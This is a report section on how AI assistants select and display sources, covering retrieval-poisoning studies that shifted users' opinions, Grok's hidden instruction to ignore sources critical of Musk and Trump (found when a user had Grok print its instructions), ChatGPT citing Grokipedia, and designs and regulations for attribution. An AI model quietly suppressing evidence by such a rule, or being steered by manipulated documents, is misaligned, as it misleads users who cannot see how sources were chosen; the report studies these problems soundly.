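Later experiments found that manipulated documents can change opinions, though these experiments simulated attacks by outsiders. In *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), 54 people used a question-answering service with either ordinary or manipulated documents. On one topic, average support was 0.76 in the group with ordinary documents and 0.59 in the group with manipulated ones.

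In *DiscourseFlip* (2026), about 52% of people who used the manipulated system shifted their opinions, while opinions stayed largely stable among users of the ordinary one. The researchers asked another group to look for manipulation or bias. On one topic, only 22% of this group identified the manipulation's target, 52% suspected something else, and 26% thought the answers were normal. The studies were small, and attackers' documents may differ from the genuine ones an operator would select. Still, the last result suggests that telling users to watch for bias isn't enough if they can't see how the system chose its documents.

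### Grok's instruction to ignore certain sources

In February 2025, users found a rule in the instructions for Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. The rule was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. It selected sources by their conclusions, so it would have excluded both a careful investigation and a baseless rumour that made this claim, but allowed an unreliable page that defended either man.

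According to eWeek, the rule came to light when a user asked Grok who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was and told it to print all the instructions it was following. The citations alone would not have revealed the rule, because they could show which sources Grok had used but not why it had left others out.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking for approval. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He also said that Musk was not involved and that the company reversed the change once people pointed it out. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) also quotes him as saying the rule was "obviously not in line with our values".

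Babuschkin argued that the system had worked because xAI lets users see Grok's instructions. This openness did allow outsiders to find the rule and object to it. But the incident showed that one employee could change which evidence users saw without anyone else at the company approving it. Open instructions also wouldn't expose every form of selection, because an operator could remove the same pages from the search results before they reach the model, without changing the instructions.

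*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. A rule like this affects how much weight the model gives a source but does not necessarily remove the source. Grok could cite a newspaper article while discounting what it reported, and a user who saw the link would not know that Grok had done so.

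### Assistants that cite Grokipedia

xAI also runs Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by AI, which it launched in October 2025. In January 2026, the Guardian tested GPT-5.2 with more than a dozen questions and found nine citations to Grokipedia, according to The Guardian's *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. The questions covered subjects such as Iranian companies and the British historian Richard Evans. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026) lists Gemini as another assistant that cited the site.

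OpenAI replied that its model draws on many public sources and uses safety filters to limit harmful links, according to Particle.news' *Tests Show ChatGPT’s GPT-5.2 Citing xAI’s AI‑Written Grokipedia on Niche Topics*. xAI responded to the Guardian with "Legacy media lies", which does not address whether the articles are accurate.

This case differs from Grok's instruction to ignore sources because there is no evidence that OpenAI chose Grokipedia to promote a particular view. OpenAI seems to let ChatGPT use any public website that its filters don't block. ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on widely covered subjects such as the January 6 attack on the US Capitol or HIV/AIDS. It cited Grokipedia mainly on obscure or sensitive subjects, which would fit the idea of a data void.

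Nine citations from a small set of questions are too few to estimate a general rate. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports a much larger count by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs found 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, about 70 times as many.

Grokipedia's articles vary in quality. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, also credits the site with showing that AI is good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet. Such details can be useful but are hard for a reader to check. The site stopped updating in April 2026, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April* (2026), and has since resumed. During the gap, a working link could lead to an article that was months out of date.

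A citation at least names Grokipedia, so a user who knows the site can decide how much to trust it. Someone who doesn't may assume from the name that volunteers wrote and checked the article, as on Wikipedia. If Grok cites Grokipedia, xAI controls both the answer and the evidence, and a user who opens the link is checking one machine-written text against another.

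## Ways of showing sources that help users judge them

A user given only a link has to open the page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer. Extra links don't reduce that work, and users can't easily get better links by asking. In *Sources of Truth*, adding "List your Sources" to mental-health questions in English raised ChatGPT's average from 27.3 citations to 37.2, but changed the averages for Perplexity and AI Overviews by only about one citation. The kinds of source hardly changed. Designers can do more by changing what appears beside the answer or by controlling which documents the model receives.

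### One answer, three displays

Suppose someone asks whether the Mill Lane bridge is open to cars, and the assistant answers, "Yes. The bridge reopened to cars in March." The assistant cites an article in the Town Herald. Here is this invented answer with three different displays:

| Display | What appears under the answer | What the user could detect without opening a page |
|---|---|---|
| Bare link | Town Herald | The answer has a source, apparently a local newspaper. |
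| Excerpt | Town Herald, 10 February: "The council expects to reopen the bridge to cars in March." | The article only predicts the reopening, so it doesn't support the answer. |
| Excerpt with a conflicting source | The same excerpt, plus a council notice, 4 April: "The bridge remains closed to vehicles until June." | The answer is probably wrong. The notice is newer and comes from the body that runs the bridge. |

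The excerpt lets users see a mismatch between the answer and its document. If the Herald had wrongly reported that the bridge was open, the excerpt would match the answer, and users could find the error only by reading the council notice. Even the third display doesn't show whether the Herald is a genuine newspaper, whether the model used its article, or which other pages the assistant left out.

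### Excerpts beside the claim

Many assistants already have a place to put an excerpt. Of the nine that Ouyang and Narechania examined, five used drop-downs and five used tooltips, which are small boxes that appear when the user hovers over a reference. The students in their study hovered more often than they clicked, so more people would probably see an excerpt in a tooltip than would open the source page. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed for their study of source icons tended to prefer drop-downs to pop-ups, and liked excerpts because they made checking easier.

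In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict of true or false, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

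In this experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies the researchers cite, people clicked on links to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time. Participants opened fewer documents when the system also gave an explanation. Among those who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one.

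The drop-downs may not be the whole reason, because no group got ordinary links for comparison, and people asked to check facts have more reason to read the evidence than people with a casual question.

Participants used the verdict 73.4% of the time when it was correct and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. This gap is much wider than the one that sources produced in the Theta experiment, but the tasks differed. Theta's users had to commit to an answer, while these participants could ask for more research without penalty. They also all had the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without it.

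Caution also leads users to hold back right verdicts. If the same rates applied to 1,000 verdicts from a system that is right 90% of the time, users would hold back 64 wrong verdicts and 239 right ones.

The experiment shows little about whether excerpts help people judge a document's credibility, because the researchers withheld the publishers' names and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to work out the sources from the format, the language and especially the use of statistics. One participant usually accepted the verdict if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", even though the sources weren't identified. Judging evidence this way could lead people to trust an unreliable page because it contains many figures.

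An excerpt can also mislead when the software cuts it badly. One claim in the experiment was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An explanation of the system's certainty presented the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as agreeing with this claim, but they came from the headline of a fact check, which denied that a professor had said this. Showing whole sentences with some surrounding text would make such errors easier to spot. Warren and colleagues warn that someone could also choose misleading excerpts deliberately, and that readers may be less likely to notice when the documents are long or complex.

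Some answers have no passage to quote because the assistant calculated them from data. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), the data were records of events in order, and the citations showed the steps of the analysis and their results. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less so. They also made people more doubtful of incorrect claims than showing the program code did. These results are consistent with better calibrated trust and suggest that users can benefit from seeing the working in a form they can follow.

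### Highlighting unsupported sentences

Software can compare each sentence of an answer with the cited passages and highlight any claims the passages don't support, so the user knows where to look first. In the bridge example, it would highlight "reopened to cars in March" because the article reports only that the reopening was expected.

The studies of highlighting that Warren and colleagues summarise had encouraging but mixed results. In one, users could check an answer more easily and trusted it more when its parts were highlighted according to how factual they were. In another, highlighting the parts with high model uncertainty reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Both kinds of highlighting differ somewhat from marking sentences that a document doesn't support.

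False alarms are one reason why users might reject correct answers. Let *u* be the share of claims that lack support, *h* the share of those that the software highlights, and *f* the share of supported claims that it highlights by mistake. Then:

share of highlights that are right = *uh* / (*uh* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

Suppose 11% of claims lack support, as in AI Overviews, and the software highlights 80% of these but also wrongly highlights 10% of the supported claims. In 1,000 claims, it would highlight 88 unsupported ones and 89 supported ones, so about half of the highlights would be wrong. It would also miss 22 unsupported claims, which users might trust more because they have no highlight. A stricter threshold would catch more of these but wrongly highlight more supported claims.

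Highlighting can't detect a falsehood that comes from the document itself. A highlighted sentence may also be true, since the model may have drawn on correct information that its documents don't contain. "Not found in the cited pages" is therefore a more accurate notice than "incorrect".

A system could also use labels like GenProve's to direct readers to the sentences that draw inferences.

### Reliability labels and who decides them

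A label on the publisher could help where its name misleads, as the Kalamazoo Beacon's does.

People seem to want this information. In early trials of the fact-checking experiment, participants often said they needed to know who had published the evidence. It is less clear that a rating would improve their judgement. None of the experiments on trust or checking described earlier put a publisher's rating beside an AI answer, and Ouyang and Narechania suggest studying credibility warnings in future research.

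The closest evidence on publisher labels comes from labels for a chatbot's own confidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment with source icons, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and of those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The effect did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect answers. If publisher labels work the same way, a mistaken label will shift users' trust about as much as an accurate one.

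A bad citation can also name a good publisher. When Ouyang and Narechania scored references from the nine assistants, Qwen's had the second-highest average for authority (3.22 out of 4) but the lowest for accuracy (2.27) and relevance (2.03). This may be partly because references that didn't exist or wouldn't open got the lowest score for accuracy and relevance, but could still score well for authority if they appeared to come from a respected publisher. A label based on the publisher's name could likewise give a high rating to Meta AI's claim about Ukrainian soldiers, which the assistant wrongly attributed to *Le Point*. The software should therefore confirm that the page exists on the publisher's own site before it shows a rating.

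Someone also has to decide the ratings, and each candidate has drawbacks:

- A ratings company can employ people to examine sites, but it can't cover every small outlet, and it may sell the ratings.
- The operator knows which pages its assistant uses but has an interest in the result. xAI, for example, would be rating Grokipedia, its own encyclopedia.
- A language model can rate any site cheaply, but may favour sites that look official.
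- A government could protect people from fraudulent sites, but could also mark its critics as unreliable.

A factual label avoids some of this dispute. "This site has published 16 stories, all about one candidate" is easier to check than a score of 40 out of 100, and it gives the reader a reason for doubt. "Owned by the Russian foreign ministry" is similarly useful. An assistant that shows a score should name the rater and link to the reasons. It should also distinguish "not rated" from "unreliable", or users may dismiss a good local newspaper that nobody has assessed.

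### Showing sources that disagree

Showing users conflicting sources can reveal evidence that a one-sided answer leaves out, such as the seven studies that found no benefit from the sleep supplement. This works only if the software searches for that evidence.

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Gradients*, built such a display for answers about scientific research:

1. The user clicks on a sentence with a citation, and the software splits it into separate claims.
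2. The user picks a claim and sees how many excerpts support or contradict it. These come from every paper the answer cites, including papers cited for other sentences.
3. The user can open an excerpt in the original paper, with an explanation of how it relates to the claim.
4. If the excerpt relies on another study, the user can often expand it to see excerpts from that study.

The display separates papers that report their own evidence from papers that cite someone else's. This matters because five papers may all cite the same experiment, which should be counted once.

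Fifteen doctoral, medical and master's students spent ten minutes with this display and ten with a tool that answered questions about the same papers. After each session, they rewrote an AI-generated claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the revisions an average of 4.00 for overall quality with the display and 2.87 with the other tool, and 4.13 and 3.07 for factual correctness. Both tools gave access to the same papers, so the difference came from how the display organised the evidence.

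The new display made opposing evidence easier to find, but many participants still didn't look for it. All 15 filtered for direct support, but only seven filtered for direct contradictions. Eight participants wrote a revision that included evidence on both sides, six of them with the new display. All six had filtered for contradicting evidence or opened a contradicting excerpt.

These results support the display for careful readers of research, but they don't show that it would improve a quick decision about a medicine or a purchase. The participants were used to academic papers, one person graded the revisions, and the researchers tested all the features together. The software was also too slow for existing assistants, and people had to find some of the papers by hand.

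A more basic limit is that the display draws only on documents the answer already cites. For the sleep supplement, it would show three supporting studies and none that contradicted them, which would make the answer look even stronger. Kambhamettu and colleagues suggest a separate search for evidence on all sides. That search could protect users from a dishonest operator only if it covered documents outside the operator's collection.

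Describing conflicting evidence in words may not be enough. In the fact-checking experiment, one group got explanations of how agreements and conflicts in the evidence affected the system's certainty. This group used 32.1% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% in the group whose explanations justified the verdict and 35.5% in the group without explanations, but Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the groups relied on the system. Some participants also found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. Warren and colleagues also describe a proposal called evaluative AI, in which a system gives evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Users would then have no recommendation to accept blindly, but they would lose the convenience that brings many people to an assistant.

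A display should also show how much evidence is on each side. For the sleep supplement, "three studies found a benefit and seven found none" is more informative than one excerpt from each side. The size and quality of the studies also matter, since one large trial can outweigh several small ones.

### Filtering documents before the model writes

The displays described so far leave users to deal with bad documents. An operator can instead remove those documents before the model writes its answer, which also protects people who never look at sources.

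Yao and colleagues found that models became more accurate when they kept only pages from the most authoritative websites. The models still got 23% to 37% of the questions wrong, though some of those errors may have come from misusing good pages.

A filter can fail by keeping an inaccurate page or by removing an accurate one. Suppose a search returns 100 pages, of which 80 are accurate, and the filter misjudges 10% of the accurate pages and 10% of the inaccurate ones. It keeps 72 accurate pages and 2 inaccurate ones, so the accurate share rises from 80% to 97%. Losing eight accurate pages does little harm if the other 72 cover the same facts, but a great deal if those eight were the only reports on a flood in a small town.

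Such losses are likely to fall on small outlets without a rating. The audit by Vykopal and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect. If GPT-5 had been limited to pages rated credible, about 19% of its statements on local issues would have lost their support, compared with 4% on health. Some of the excluded pages may have deserved removal, but a filter that treats "not rated" as "not credible" removes unrated pages regardless of their quality.

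Weighting is less drastic. Each page *i* gets a weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, and the system favours the answer whose supporting pages have the highest total:

score(*a*) = sum of *w*<sub>i</sub> over the pages that support answer *a*

Suppose two national travel sites, each with a weight of 0.8, list the Mill Lane bridge as open, while a resident's blog, with a weight of 0.3, has a photograph from this morning that shows it closed. A system that adds the weights would choose "open" by 1.6 to 0.3. If one travel site had copied the other, the system should count them once, but it would still choose "open" by 0.8 to 0.3. General credibility is a poor guide here because the least credible publisher has the best evidence.

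Weighting keeps the blog in the collection, so the assistant can still show it as a conflicting source, whereas a filter would hide it from both the model and the user. An operator that does filter could at least state how many pages it removed and why, and let users open the list. Otherwise users can't tell a filter for reliability from one that protects the operator.

### Voice assistants

A voice assistant such as Alexa or Siri can't put a link in a spoken sentence, so it has to name the source aloud, send it to a screen, or do both.

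Saying "The bridge is open to cars, according to the Town Herald" takes about four seconds at 150 words a minute. The listener learns the publisher's name, as a reader would from a bare link, but can't hover over it or see the web address. This makes a name that sounds like a real newspaper especially hard to question.

Speech can also convey a conflict between sources: "In February the council expected to reopen the bridge in March, but its April notice keeps it closed until June." This takes about eight seconds to say and gives the listener the most important information. Reading out several excerpts would take much longer, and listeners can't skim or easily compare them.

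Sending a voice assistant's sources to a phone keeps the spoken answer short but delays the check. Few people open links that are already in front of them, so even fewer would probably return to one later, and a driver may have acted on the answer by then. A sensible compromise is for the assistant to say the source's name and date and mention any serious disagreement, then send the excerpts to a screen. The main experiments on trust and checking all used screens, so their results may not apply to speech.

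### What the rules require in late 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure that AI is involved, but does not require an assistant to name its sources. Providers must ensure that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

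An assistant could therefore meet these duties without mentioning the Town Herald. Article 53 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary covers the whole training set and doesn't link any answer to a document.

The UK has gone further, but only for Google. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, from June 2026, requires Google to take reasonable steps to attribute publishers' content clearly and accurately in AI search features and to give users a clear way to reach that content. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement*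 (2026).

This duty covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, when Google shows them to people in the UK. It does not cover the Gemini assistant or assistants from other companies. The notice has no separate provision for spoken answers.

The rule doesn't prescribe a design, so a bare link might be enough. Many publishers and other respondents wanted a more specific standard, such as "prominent" attribution. The CMA explained its decision in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), saying that people can reasonably disagree about the best design and that detailed rules could harm users' experience or hinder innovation.

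The CMA also dropped a draft reference to sources that make a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google had objected that this might force it to show dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA accepted that the term was ambiguous and that identifying such sources was technically difficult. Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to establish whether a model used the page it cites. Google has a point that a long list would be hard to use, but if an unreliable page did shape an answer, omitting it would hide a good reason to doubt that answer.

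Google must also publish an explanation of its approach. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* say this should include how Google identifies which content to attribute, how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions, and how it handles factual errors. Google doesn't have to publish error rates, because the CMA was concerned that doing so would put it at a disadvantage if its competitors published none. The CMA also rejected a dedicated complaints process for incorrect attribution, partly because Google's index covers billions of websites. Publishers can use the existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or withdraw the affected pages from Google's AI features.

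Google must let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers, with controls for individual pages due by March 2027. This gives publishers more bargaining power, but if many reputable newspapers withdrew, users would get answers that rely more on the remaining pages.

The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) also affects which sources users see. It requires Google to rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI search features, and to be transparent about how it ranks them. A credibility filter could presumably meet this standard if Google applied the same criteria to every site. Those criteria could still disadvantage small local publishers, for example by favouring sites that many others link to.
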